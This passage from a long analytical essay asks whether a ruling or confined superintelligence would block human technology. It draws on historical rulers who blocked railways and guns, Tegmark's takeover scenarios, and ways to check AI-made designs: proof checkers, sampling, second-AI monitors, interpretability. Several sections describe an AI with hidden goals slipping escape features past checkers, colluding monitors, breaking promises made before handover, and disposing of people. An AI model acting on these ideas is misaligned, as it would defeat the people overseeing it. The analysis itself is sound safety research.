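The right-hand side is multiplied by *α* because a ruler who adopts the technology and survives has a larger economy to tax. The table uses invented numbers, in which the technology raises output by 10 per cent and the ruler's advantage is three times as large without the technology as with it.

| Ruler's advantage (*μ*) | Chance of survival if it adopts | Chance if it blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Decision |
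|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (0) | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopt |
| Moderate (0.2) | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | 1.00 | Block |
| Very large (0.5) | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopt |

Only the ruler in the middle row, who is safe as long as nothing changes, does better by blocking technology. A ruler with no advantage faces equally good challengers, and refusing a useful invention would give citizens another reason to choose a challenger. A ruler with a very large advantage can adopt any invention and still be in power next year.

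Rulers are also more likely to block technology when holding power brings them income that industry would not increase, such as rents from land worked by serfs. They are less likely to block it when the workforce is well educated, because industry would then bring larger gains. A foreign threat also usually discourages blocking, since a country that falls behind may be invaded, and the invader would remove the ruler anyway.

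### Railways and revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to explain why some European countries industrialized much earlier than others. British landowners controlled politics at the start of the nineteenth century and let industry grow, even though it created the groups that later made them share power. The House of Lords protected the landowners' interests until after 1906, and many landowners had money in trade as well as land.

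In Prussia, the largest German state, the landed nobles known as Junkers at first opposed factories in the east for fear of socialism, and officials were suspicious of the early railways. After the revolutions of 1848, the Junkers secured their position through an alliance with industrialists, and their resistance faded. Germany's industrial output per person rose from 15 in 1860 to 85 in 1913, on an index where Britain's output per person in 1900 is 100. Over the same period, Austria-Hungary's rose from 11 to 32 and Russia's from 8 to 20.

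The clearest example is Emperor Francis I of Austria, who refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country", a phrase Acemoglu and Robinson take from the historian Jerome Blum. According to *Named for Imperial Highnesses*, a history of the Habsburg railways, the banker Salomon Rothschild made the first application, and Francis saw it as a danger to absolute monarchy. The police also expected that trains would make it harder to keep track of people. Francis died in 1835, his successor Ferdinand I approved the line the next year, and by July 1839 trains were running the 130 kilometres from Vienna to Brno.

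The Russian example is weaker than Acemoglu and Robinson suggest. They write that Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas I, who reigned from 1825 to 1855, because the state feared that industry would bring political change. In fact, Nicholas approved a short line from St Petersburg to his palace at Tsarskoye Selo, which opened in 1837. In 1842 he ordered a much longer one to Moscow, although all his ministers opposed it (Levin 2021, *The First Main Line in Russia*). He also approved a line from Warsaw to the Austrian border for military reasons. According to the trade magazine RailStaff, that line was first used to carry troops to crush an uprising in Hungary.

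His ministers argued mostly about money. The finance minister, Egor Kankrin, said that a railway from St Petersburg to Kazan was several centuries premature, that steam engines would consume the forests, and that the wagons needed to move an army would stand idle in peacetime. *Polemics of the 1830-1840s on Railway Transport Role* (Kolpakov, 2021) reports that he also had one political worry, that peasants who earned money by carting goods might lose it and become restless. At the end of the reign, Russia had only about 1,050 kilometres of railway, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's total. Fear of revolution may have contributed to that, but so did debt and bad forecasts.

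Nicholas's choices also show that a ruler can allow a technology but keep control of it. He wanted the state to fund and own the Moscow line. His government had earlier rejected a proposal from the engineer Franz Anton von Gerstner, who wanted the exclusive right to build railways anywhere in the empire for 20 years. A ruler who owns a railway can use it to move soldiers to a rebellion faster than rebels can use it to travel, so the railway may make the ruler more secure.

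After Russia lost the Crimean War, Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, began building railways on a large scale and freed the serfs. Industry grew quickly, an urban working class grew with it, and revolution broke out in 1905. Rulers had some reason to think that industry would endanger the monarchy.

### Japan and the gun

Japan is the most famous case of a country that is supposed to have given up a technology. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, told the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). According to a Kirkus Reviews summary that year, Japanese gunsmiths had improved on the European weapon and the gun had beaten the sword by 1575, but after 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for more than 200 years, until American warships arrived. The Nippon Foundation quotes a passage in which Perrin offered this as a model for controlling nuclear weapons. Perrin also thought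 it proved that a prosperous and civilized country could do without economic growth. Watt (1979), who reviewed the book in *a giant step back*, could not see how it proved that at all.

Japanese historians reject the basic claim, as Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?*. Villagers in the main parts of one domain, Kumamoto, had 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, after the supposed turning point. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class had 200. Villagers used their guns to hunt and to scare boar and deer away from crops. When they rose against a lord, they brought guns to signal with and very rarely shot at anyone, and lords mostly refrained from shooting at them. Both sides seem to have understood that breaking this custom would hurt them more than it helped.

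The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled Japan from 1603 to 1867, restricted how guns were made and sold. According to *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García, 2026), gunsmiths at the main official centre had to report to the government before selling a gun, and received a stipend whether or not they made any, so they would not be tempted to sell secretly. Output in the city of Sakai fell from 3,883 guns in 1653 to about 500 a year around 1700. Perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 guns remained in circulation, most of them old. The Japanese knew about the flintlock, a more advanced firing mechanism, from 1643, but it never replaced the matchlock.

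Under the shoguns, the Japanese kept their guns but largely stopped improving them. It is hard to say how much of this was the government's doing, because two centuries of peace would have reduced the demand for better weapons even without any rules. But the shoguns clearly tried to keep powerful lords from arming, and their fear turned out to be justified. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, a weakened government had to let the lords rearm, and in 1868 some of those lords helped overthrow it.

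### From human rulers to a machine

These cases are good evidence that rulers sometimes refuse useful technology to protect themselves, but not of how often this happens. Acemoglu and Robinson chose a handful of countries and call their own interpretations "necessarily speculative". They have no separate measure of how secure each ruler felt, so it is easy to decide afterwards that the rulers who industrialized must have been the secure ones. Arslanov (2016) accuses them of systematic bias in the historical cases they use for their wider theory of institutions. That criticism is not aimed at the 2006 model, but Acemoglu and Robinson's mistake about Russian railways is a reason to check its other cases.

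The death of rulers and the threat of foreign powers both helped end blocking in Europe and Japan, and both would be missing under a controlling superintelligence. Rothschild needed only to outlive an emperor. In the model, some progress occurs even when every ruler wants to block it, because each new ruler adopts the technology the last one refused. A machine that nobody can replace would have no successors to do this. Russia faced foreign enemies in the Crimean War, and Japan faced the American fleet, but a singleton would have no foreign powers to fear unless it expected to meet alien ones.

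A human ruler also depends on other people's inventions, but a superintelligence may not. Whether it does matters as much to whether it would block technology as how secure its power is.

### A simple rule for blocking

The following rule is much cruder than Acemoglu and Robinson's model and is only an illustration. Let *d* be the chance, added by an invention, that the ruler loses power. Let *V* be the value of that power to the ruler, and let *g* be the ruler's gain from the invention, in the same units. A selfish ruler blocks the invention if

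*d* × *V* > *g*.

If *V* is 1,000 and *g* is 5, the ruler blocks an invention when *d* exceeds 0.5 per cent. It would accept an invention that added a risk of 0.4 per cent, because the expected loss of 4 is smaller than the gain of 5, but would refuse one that added 0.6 per cent.

A superintelligence might be so far ahead of people that *d* was nearly zero for almost anything they could build. It would then have no reason to block, like the ruler in the bottom row of the earlier table. But unlike an emperor who refused the railway and went without one, a superintelligence could stop people from designing a reactor and design a better one itself. Its gain from the human version might therefore be 0.01 instead of 5, and it would start blocking when *d* reached 0.001 per cent.

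The next table applies both assumptions to five inventions, with made-up risks. In the last column, the ruler gains almost nothing from human inventions but is also so secure that every risk is 1,000 times smaller.

| Invention | Added risk (*d*) | Ruler needs human inventions (*g* = 5) | Ruler hardly needs them (*g* = 0.01) | Hardly needs them, but 1,000 times safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New painkiller | 0.0001% | Free | Free | Free |
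| Fusion reactor | 0.01% | Free | Blocked | Free |
| Unbreakable encryption | 0.1% | Free | Blocked | Free |
| Factories that copy themselves | 0.8% | Blocked | Blocked | Free |
| Rival superintelligence | 20% | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

A more secure ruler would therefore not necessarily leave people freer. In this example the ruler's gain falls by a factor of 500, so its risks have to fall by more than that before people are freer than they would be under a ruler who needed their inventions. Either could fall faster. The value of power also matters. A machine that expected to rule for a billion years might put *V* at a million instead of a thousand. It would then block anything that added more than one chance in 100 million of losing power, which in the fourth column includes the painkiller.

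The rule leaves out the effort of blocking, which would lead a ruler to block less. If finding and stopping an invention left the ruler 2 units worse off, the threshold at *g* = 0.01 would rise from 0.001 to about 0.2 per cent, and people could have reactors and encryption again. Tokugawa officials had to keep registers, issue licences and send inspectors. But a superintelligence that already watched everyone for signs of a rival could also watch for reactors with little extra effort, so this protection might be weak.

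A superintelligence might also prefer to restrict access to a technology rather than ban it. Nicholas kept the Moscow railway under state control, and Japanese villagers held guns under licence. A superintelligence could let people use power from reactors it built and ran, much as the benevolent dictator could supply medicines while forbidding DNA printers.

The answer could change over time. A superintelligence that had recently taken control might depend on people to make its chips and run its power stations, so it would want those industries to advance even while it feared what else people might do with them. This situation is close to Bales's Goldilocks zone. Once the superintelligence had its own factories, it would gain far less from human industry, perhaps before it felt completely safe. Human technology would probably be in most danger then, because the superintelligence would still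 have some reasons to forbid it and would no longer need it.

### Why a selfish ruler would keep people at all

If human inventions are worth almost nothing to the ruler, it may also place little value on human beings, who take up land and energy and are the source of every risk in the table. Tegmark suggests that a superintelligence might see people as a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources. He notes that humans keep thousands of hydrogen bombs ready to launch, and that they have driven eight of eleven elephant species extinct although the elephants never threatened them. A ruler indifferent to people might wipe them out before deciding which technologies to allow.

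In Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, the ruling superintelligence still keeps some people because doing so takes few resources and they amuse it, as pandas and vintage computers amuse people now. It feeds them, keeps them safe and gives them enough to do that they are interesting to watch. Tegmark expects their lives to be less fulfilling than they could be, because people design zoos more for the visitors' enjoyment than for the animals' happiness.

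A superintelligence that collected the Sun's light could leave people their daylight and lose very little, since Earth receives about one part in two billion of it. But most people would not pay a penny to save an anthill from a building site, and a machine with no interest in people at all would likewise have no reason to leave them that light.

If a superintelligence kept people in a zoo, the technology it allowed them would depend on why it found them interesting. If it wanted to preserve them as a museum preserves an old computer, it might hold them at the technology of a particular decade and forbid even a harmless new painkiller. If it wanted to see what people would invent by themselves, it would do better to leave them alone, though it would still take away anything that could help them escape.

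Restricting technology might even be what allows people to survive under a ruler that keeps them out of curiosity. Suppose the ruler values satisfying that curiosity at 0.01 and its power at 1,000. It would keep people only if they added less than 0.001 per cent to its chance of losing power. People with laboratories and missiles might exceed that limit. Leaving them only ploughs and bicycles would bring the risk below it, so the ruler could take away their technology instead of getting rid of them.

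### Trade and promises

People would be safer if they had something the ruler wanted. According to the standard argument for trade, two parties can both gain even when one is better at everything. Suppose the machine can make 1,000 tools or 1,000 songs an hour, and a person can make one tool or ten songs. The person offers ten songs for two tools, and so gets for an hour's work what would have taken two hours to make. The machine spends about 7 seconds making the tools, when making the songs itself would have taken 36.

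Trade would also loosen the ruler's restrictions. If it raised the ruler's gain from a human invention from 0.01 to 1, the threshold for blocking would rise from 0.001 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the fusion reactor would be allowed again. Trade would have this effect only for inventions that improved what people had to sell.

However, the argument depends on the person keeping the land and food they need to go on singing. If the machine could use the same land and energy to run equipment that made 10,000 songs an hour, it would gain more by taking them than by trading. Horses were still useful after engines arrived, but many were no longer worth the price of their feed. Trade would protect people best if the ruler valued something only they could supply, such as songs it wanted because a human had written them, but such a ruler would already be close to caring about people. The ruler could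 also get the songs by forcing people to work, though that would have its own drawbacks.

Before giving a superintelligence any power, its makers could also ask it to promise to leave people alive and free to invent, in return for being switched on. As with the fallen ruler's pension, nobody could enforce the promise after the handover, because the machine would be the stronger party. A selfish machine would have reason to make the promise but not to keep it, unless keeping promises was one of its final goals or it expected to meet somebody later who would care about its record. Makers who could inspect the machine well enough to confirm that it would keep its word could rely on the promise, but they could probably also have given it better goals to begin with.

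The wording of the AI's instructions would matter even if the AI was completely honest. In another version of the zookeeper story, Tegmark imagines that the makers designed an AI to keep at least a billion people safe and happy. It does so by confining them in a giant happiness factory with virtual reality and recreational drugs, and uses the rest of the Earth for something else. Nobody in the factory invents anything, even though the AI has done what it was designed to do. To protect human technology, the makers would have to explicitly ask for the freedom to invent, and decide in advance what happens when somebody invents something that the ruler has good reason to fear.

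## A confined superintelligence and the technology people could safely use

Developers who could not be sure of a superintelligence's goals might keep it under human control and have it invent things for them. Tegmark calls this scenario the "enslaved god" and thinks some AI researchers aim for it by default. People would get cures and machines that they could never have designed themselves. They would also have to decide which inventions were safe to use, and Tegmark expects cautious people to reject many of them.

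His argument takes only a few sentences in *Life 3.0*. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. The owners confine the machine because they do not know that it wants what they want.
2. A machine with other goals could design something that does what the owners asked and also serves a purpose of its own, such as gaining its freedom.
3. Owners who do not understand the invention cannot tell whether it has a hidden purpose.
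4. Owners who understand the plans but let the machine do the building cannot be sure that the finished object matches the plans.
5. Cautious owners will therefore use only what they can both understand and build.
6. Many of a superintelligence's best inventions will fail that test, so its owners will have less technology than people living with a free superintelligence.

Whether people would get more technology from a confined superintelligence than from a free one depends on how the free one behaves. A benevolent dictator shares nearly everything it invents, so the owners of a confined superintelligence would have far less technology than the dictator's subjects. A gatekeeper shares nothing, so people would be better off with even a few inventions a year from a confined superintelligence. They would probably also do better than under the protector god, because a confined superintelligence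 can explain its inventions openly instead of dropping hints.

In Tegmark's account, the more the owners fear the machine, the less of its technology they can use. They should refuse an invention if the chance that it has a hidden purpose, multiplied by what they would lose if it did, is greater than what they would gain from using it. If they stood to lose a million times what they would gain from a typical invention, they would need to know that fewer than one invention in a million had a hidden purpose. They could not learn this from the machine's good record, because a machine waiting for a chance to act against them would have a good record too.

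Having to build everything themselves could delay people's use of a new technology by decades. A new medicine may need a tool that nobody has, and that tool may need another one first. If people had to build eight such tools one after another, and each took three years to understand and build, the medicine would be delayed by 24 years, even if the AI had designed all the tools in an afternoon.

### Rules that make a machine less able

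In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it clearly less able than a machine without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous kind. He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that rules or physical confinement would let people examine such a machine's results and use them safely. Vinge also considered physical confinement impractical.

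In Tegmark's scenario, the owners can leave the machine's abilities intact and discard most of what it offers, whereas Vinge's rules make the machine itself less capable. In both cases, an owner who takes fewer precautions gets more technology.

Vinge offered no measurements, and competition can also reward safety. Airlines, for example, buy aircraft with many safety features because crashes are bad for business. His argument is strongest when the harm falls on other people or comes after the careless owner has already won. A superintelligence could easily cause both kinds of harm.

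He still found the dream of a safe superintelligence wonderful. He imagined a willing slave with 1,000 times its owner's abilities that could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. But people would have to decide which wishes were safe, and that work would take up their time.

### A thousand designs and fifty checks

Suppose a confined superintelligence offers its owners 1,000 designs a year and their experts can fully check 50. Under the understand-and-build rule, the owners can use 5 per cent of its output. This might still be far more than human inventors would have produced alone, so people could have much better technology than they would have had without the AI, even if they remained well behind it.

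If they chose the right 50, they would lose much less than 95 per cent of the value. If the second-best design is worth half as much as the best, the third-best a third as much, and so on, the top 50 account for about 60 per cent of the total value. But someone has to rank the designs before anyone has checked them, and if the AI does the ranking, it decides what the experts look at. The owners could avoid this by naming 50 problems they want solved, but they would then miss inventions that nobody had thought to ask for.

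The next table shows some ways to deal with more designs. It assumes that 10 of the 1,000 are dangerous and that a full check always catches them.

| What the owners do | Designs dealt with each year | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check 50 fully | 50 | Little, but 950 designs go to waste |
| Train twice as many experts | 100 | Hurried training lowers the standard |
| Spend a quarter of the time on each design | 200 | Some dangerous designs get through |
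| Ask for simpler designs that take a fifth of the time to check | 250 | The simpler versions may not work as well |
| Rely on machine-checked proofs for software | 410 | The proof may cover the wrong property |
| Have a second AI check everything | 1,000 | The second AI may share the inventor's purpose |
| Check a random 50 and accept everything if they pass | 1,000 | The sample may miss every dangerous design |

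The 200 designs will include about two dangerous ones a year. If a quick check catches 90 per cent of those, one will get through roughly every five years. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a dangerous design could do, since the term could cover both a faulty toaster and something that starts an epidemic.

Random samples catch common faults more reliably than rare ones. If 100 of the 1,000 designs were dangerous, a sample of 50 would miss them all less than 1 per cent of the time. With 10 dangerous designs, it would miss them all about 60 per cent of the time. It would miss a single dangerous design 95 per cent of the time, and one might be all that a machine with a hidden purpose needs.

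If an AI inventor produced ten dangerous designs a year, a second AI that missed one in 100 would let one through about every ten years, as long as its mistakes were unrelated to the inventor's goals. If the same training had given both AIs the same hidden goal, the second could let through all ten in the first year.

The software row covers a case in which 400 of the designs are programs with proofs attached, and experts need only a tenth of the usual time to read what each proof establishes. Together the programs take up 40 of the 50 places, which leaves ten for the other 600 designs. Owners who wanted to approve as many inventions as possible would therefore get a lot of software and very few medicines.

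None of these methods would keep up for long with an AI that continued to improve. If the AI's output doubled every year while the number of experts grew by 10 per cent a year, after five years it would produce 32,000 designs a year and the experts would check about 80. People would get more new technology each year than before, but they would be using only 0.25 per cent of the AI's designs.

Mathematicians already have a mild version of this problem. The AI company OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers in October 2026, according to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reported that, for a later batch, the company asked outside experts to examine and explain the results and left the release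 of the physics material to them.

### How a proof checker works

Mathematics is where people have gone furthest in trusting results they did not find. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people leave it to a computer. Most mathematicians who check proofs this way use a program called Lean.

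For example, a proof that two even numbers always add up to an even number can start by writing them as 2*a* and 2*b*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Their sum is 2*a* + 2*b*, which equals 2(*a* + *b*), and twice a whole number is even. For a proof checker, the author must also give the rule that permits each step. The checker compares every step with its rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them. It does not need information about why the result matters or how anyone thought of it.

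A small part of Lean, called the kernel, does the final check of a proof. A person can study the kernel even when the proof is far too long to read. The owners of a superintelligence could therefore apply the understand-and-build rule to the kernel but not to the proof.

The kernel is still software, so it can have bugs. AI became very good at finding them in 2026, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people wondered whether an AI might exploit a bug to pass off a false proof, but Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen one try unless asked to. Mathematicians guard against bugs by running several checkers written by different people, since the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them. Breitner has also written a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false proof. A superintelligence might look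 harder for a bug than any AI has so far, so its owners would want all of these precautions.

A checker also does not verify that the statement is the one people meant. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard gives a two-line version that looks right but allows zero. Because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false, and Lean would never accept a proof of it. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove than the real theorem is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

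The statement itself can be hard to read. For the theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, the definitions alone take up about 5,600 lines, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Of about 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a hurried reader might have assumed so.

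### Results that people have checked but not absorbed

Some discoveries are hard to make but easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerned a certain kind of formula for moving points around. It held that if the formula never flattens or folds the space near any point, another formula of the same kind can always undo it. In 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a counterexample in more than two dimensions. It was short enough to fit in a social media post, according to SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula*. Checking it means confirming that the formula meets the conjecture's condition but cannot be undone, for example because it sends two different points to the same place.

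Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with Claude, is at the other extreme. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One independent checker went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes, according to Andrew Sutherland's log in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reported that, according to the mathematician Daniel Litt, no human understood it yet.

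People have started to understand the proof. Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) describes a 265-page guide by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein. The guide's working version still relied on the code for a central part of the argument. Within five days of the announcement, Anthropic researchers and an AI agent had cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. An AI can therefore help people understand its work after they have confirmed that it is correct.

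For the invariant subspace problem, checking the proof and understanding it were nearly the same task. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved rule for moving the points of a Hilbert space, a certain infinite-dimensional space, must keep some smaller part of that space within itself. In November 2026, Claude proved that the answer is no by building a rule that does not, and Anthropic published the proof on 2 December. The paper is five pages long, the Lean version has 3,640 lines, and Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, according to CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026).

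Someone still had to check that the code stated the famous problem correctly. Mathematicians had known examples of such rules in Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces, since the 1970s, so a proof about Banach spaces would not have been new. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) traced every definition in the statement and confirmed that it concerned Hilbert spaces. The auditors also rebuilt the proof separately and ran it through three checkers.

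OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, released on 4 December, shows how a check can cover only part of a discovery. An internal model constructed "exotic" spheres, which can in principle be stretched into ordinary four-dimensional spheres, but never without creases. The six papers run to about 465 pages. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*, a computer-checked proof in Lean establishes that exotic spheres exist, by a different route from the papers, but does not cover further results, such as the claim that there are infinitely many different ones. The mathematician Paul Wedrich said in UA.News' *OpenAI заявила про спростування гладкої гіпотези Пуанкаре* that specialists had only begun to study the details. A careful user could rely on the existence of exotic spheres at once and wait for specialists to check the other results.

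These results are good evidence that Tegmark's rule is stricter than it needs to be for mathematics. People have to understand what a theorem states and why they trust the checker, but they can put off understanding the proof. Until mathematicians can follow the proof, though, they will find it hard to build on its ideas without the AI.

Strange ideas are not always hard to explain. The computer scientist Amnon Shashua said that Claude settled another old question, about the limits of computation, with tools no human mathematician would have thought to use. Claude also wrote a persuasive 70-page article about the solution, according to Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*.

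### Why a medicine is harder to check

Software is harder to check than a theorem but easier to check than a medicine. In a 2026 talk, Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, described how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, and proved that compressing a file with the new version and then decompressing it always returns the original. Testing could not establish this, because there are far too many possible files to try.

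But a program that did not compress anything would satisfy the same theorem. The theorem also covers only files smaller than about a gigabyte, and it does not limit how long the program may run. Users who want compression, support for larger files or a time limit have to specify each one separately, and they can't specify requirements they haven't thought of.

With a medicine, they would have to think of much more. To require that it "cures the disease and does no serious harm", they would have to define serious harm for every kind of patient, alongside every other drug the patient takes, for the rest of the patient's life. Thalidomide, sold from 1957, helped adults to sleep, but it also caused severe defects in thousands of babies whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. Its sellers had not tested for that harm.

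Even a complete definition would not allow a proof. The checker's rules are part of mathematics, but people have to discover the rules of the human body, and they have discovered only some of them. A proof about a drug would be a proof about a model of the body, and would be no more reliable than that model. Similarly, Infobae quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that AI's recent progress in areas with automatic checks does not carry over to tasks that need experiments in the real world.

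Trials can make up for some of this ignorance. If 3,000 people take a drug and none suffers a certain harm, doctors can be about 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. That may be good enough for a drug that treats a deadly disease, but it would be a poor guarantee for something everyone on Earth was going to take, since one in 1,000 of eight billion people is eight million.

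Trials are also better at detecting accidental harms than deliberately hidden ones. Doctors could rely on anaesthetics they did not understand partly because nobody had designed ether to deceive them. A superintelligence with a hidden purpose could design a drug that harmed nobody for 20 years, and a five-year trial would miss the danger. So the case for Tegmark's rule is strongest for physical inventions from a machine that people have good reason to distrust. If people had good evidence that the machine was honest, they could treat its medicines much like any others.

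### Proving that a system is safe

Some researchers want to prove properties of the AI systems themselves. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that any AI acting on its own should come with guarantees that limit what it can do. He uses "guarantee" to mean a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe that probability. Engineers in other dangerous industries already publish such figures, such as the average time between failures.

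The most ambitious version is to construct a program and formally prove that it has a certain property, such as that a human can shut it down. Aguirre credits this idea to Omohundro, Tegmark and others. When he wrote, this was possible only for quite short programs and simple properties, but he hoped AI would extend it to complex programs and even to AI itself. AI has since become much better at writing long proofs, so the harder part may now be deciding what to prove.

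Suppose that a superintelligence writes a program that chooses doses for an insulin pump, and nobody understands it. People could write their own short program to block any dose above a fixed limit before it reaches the pump. They could then prove that the pump's software never orders a dose above that limit, whatever the superintelligence's program recommends. Patients would benefit from an invention that the understand-and-build rule would have forbidden.

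The proof would not make the pump completely safe. Too little insulin can also kill, so the pump would need a lower limit too, and the right limits vary by patient and by meal. Limits tight enough to rule out every dangerous dose might leave the clever program with almost nothing to decide, which is Vinge's complaint on a small scale.

Proving that the superintelligence had no hidden purposes would be far more useful, because its owners could then stop checking 1,000 designs a year for them. But nobody has a mathematical definition of a hidden purpose. Even "a human can shut it down" is hard to define fully, because a proof can show that the program stops when it receives a certain signal, but not that anybody will be willing to send the signal.

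Aguirre would avoid much of the difficulty by building only AI tools that people can control, and he accepts that some cures would take longer as a result.

### Trying to read the machine

Owners who could not prove that a machine was honest might try to look inside it. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI model, and Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms fully. Jack Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team has now shifted towards safety work that could help within about 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, but tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have worked better. Anthropic uses these tools in its monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

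*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains part of the difficulty. A single artificial neuron usually contributes to several unrelated parts of a neural network's computation, so researchers cannot read the network like a computer program, as they had hoped. Even after they separate these parts, two that never act together can have a strong connection between them. That connection looks like part of how the network works but may do nothing useful, so researchers cannot tell from its strength alone whether it matters.

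Like Anthropic's team, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Owners also cannot count on a model to write down its reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing it down.

Today's AI models therefore pass only half of Tegmark's test, since their developers can build them but do not fully understand them. An owner who applied the test strictly would have to refuse any trained network that a confined superintelligence offered as a solution, which might rule out many of its best designs. The superintelligence could instead offer an ordinary program that did the same job, if one existed, but that program might be slower or too long for anyone to read.

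The difficulty also weakens the case for relying on a second AI, the most tempting shortcut in the thousand-designs example, because owners who cannot read the inventor's goals cannot read the second AI's goals either. Future tools may make goals easier to read, and a superintelligence might help develop them, but its owners would then have to check the tools.

### Rival owners

The scenario so far involves a single group of owners who can take as long as they like. Tegmark thinks the situation would be unstable if competing groups each had a confined superintelligence. A group that believed it had the stronger machine would be tempted to attack first, and the weaker side would be tempted to prioritize winning over keeping its own machine under control.

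Rivals would feel pressure to skip checks even without a war. Suppose that one unchecked design in 10,000 would ruin everybody, and that full checks would catch every such design. An owner who used 1,000 unchecked designs a year would create a 9.5 per cent chance of ruin each year, or about 63 per cent over a decade. If a rival did the same with different designs, the yearly chance would be about 18 per cent. The rival could cut this to 9.5 per cent by checking everything, but would then get only 50 inventions a year while the other owner got 1,000. Many people would find it hard to give up so many inventions and still face about half the danger.

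The two would do much better by agreeing to check everything, provided each could tell whether the other was keeping its word. Today's AI companies are a weak precedent. On 29 September, six of them signed a White House accord on superintelligence, which Vishal Mathur's *AI’s familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn’t for everyone* (2026) describes as voluntary and one page long. Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safety and security. Barkha Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered even that delay substantial, because leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

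Owners who fell behind might also let the machine decide more for itself. In *AI #197*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects very strong forces to push people towards handing control to a superintelligence once they have built one. If checking designs slowed an owner down, that would be an obvious job to hand over.

### Power and wisdom

The understand-and-build rule protects owners from the machine's goals but doesn't restrict what they do in pursuit of their own. They might understand a new weapon perfectly, build it and use it. Tegmark thinks the people in control could create anything from a world without disease or poverty to a brutally repressive one. They could also keep every invention for themselves, in which case human rulers would be withholding technology from everyone else.

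He describes a race between the power of the technology and the wisdom with which people use it. If the power grows faster than the wisdom, the owners may destroy themselves or lose control of the machine. The rule helps a little, because it keeps the power from growing faster than people can understand the technology. Someone who spends two years learning how a device works also has two years to think about what could go wrong. But a country needs much longer to learn how to live with a bomb than a person needs to master its physics.

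The owners' goals may also change. Tegmark warns that decent aims could turn into horrible ones over a few generations, even if nothing goes wrong with the machine. He therefore thinks that anyone who favours this arrangement should urgently study how to govern it, and he names four balances that the owners would have to strike. Each would affect which inventions people got:

- Centralization. One leader can approve a vaccine in a day, but power corrupts, and the next leader may be worse. A large committee is steadier and may take years.
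- Threats from inside. A few inspectors could conspire to keep the best inventions for themselves. If the owners divided the work among many offices to prevent this, an invention might need 30 signatures and never get them.
- Threats from outside. Inspectors who listened to everybody could learn about mistakes quickly, but outsiders, or the AI itself, could talk them into changing their values. If they listened to nobody, they would go on making the same mistakes.
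- Stability of goals. After 200 years, inspectors might be approving every design without reading it. They might equally be refusing inventions that a new method of proof had made safe, because their founders had never heard of it.

Most organizations fall apart within decades. The Catholic Church is the only one Tegmark can name that has lasted two thousand years, and its critics complain both that it has changed too much and too little.

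## What servitude could cost the AI and the people who depend on it

Good government among the owners would protect people from one another, but it would not protect the AI. If a confined superintelligence has experiences, its owners may be keeping someone in solitary confinement. If it has its own aims, it may hold back its best work. Owners who let it think for them for decades may also forget how to manage without it.

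### Making confinement kinder

Tegmark says that slave owners always found ways to justify slavery. The nineteenth-century American politician John C. Calhoun, for example, argued that Africans were better off enslaved in America. Tegmark expects people to make similar excuses for owning a superintelligence, so he looks for forms of ownership that would need no excuse.

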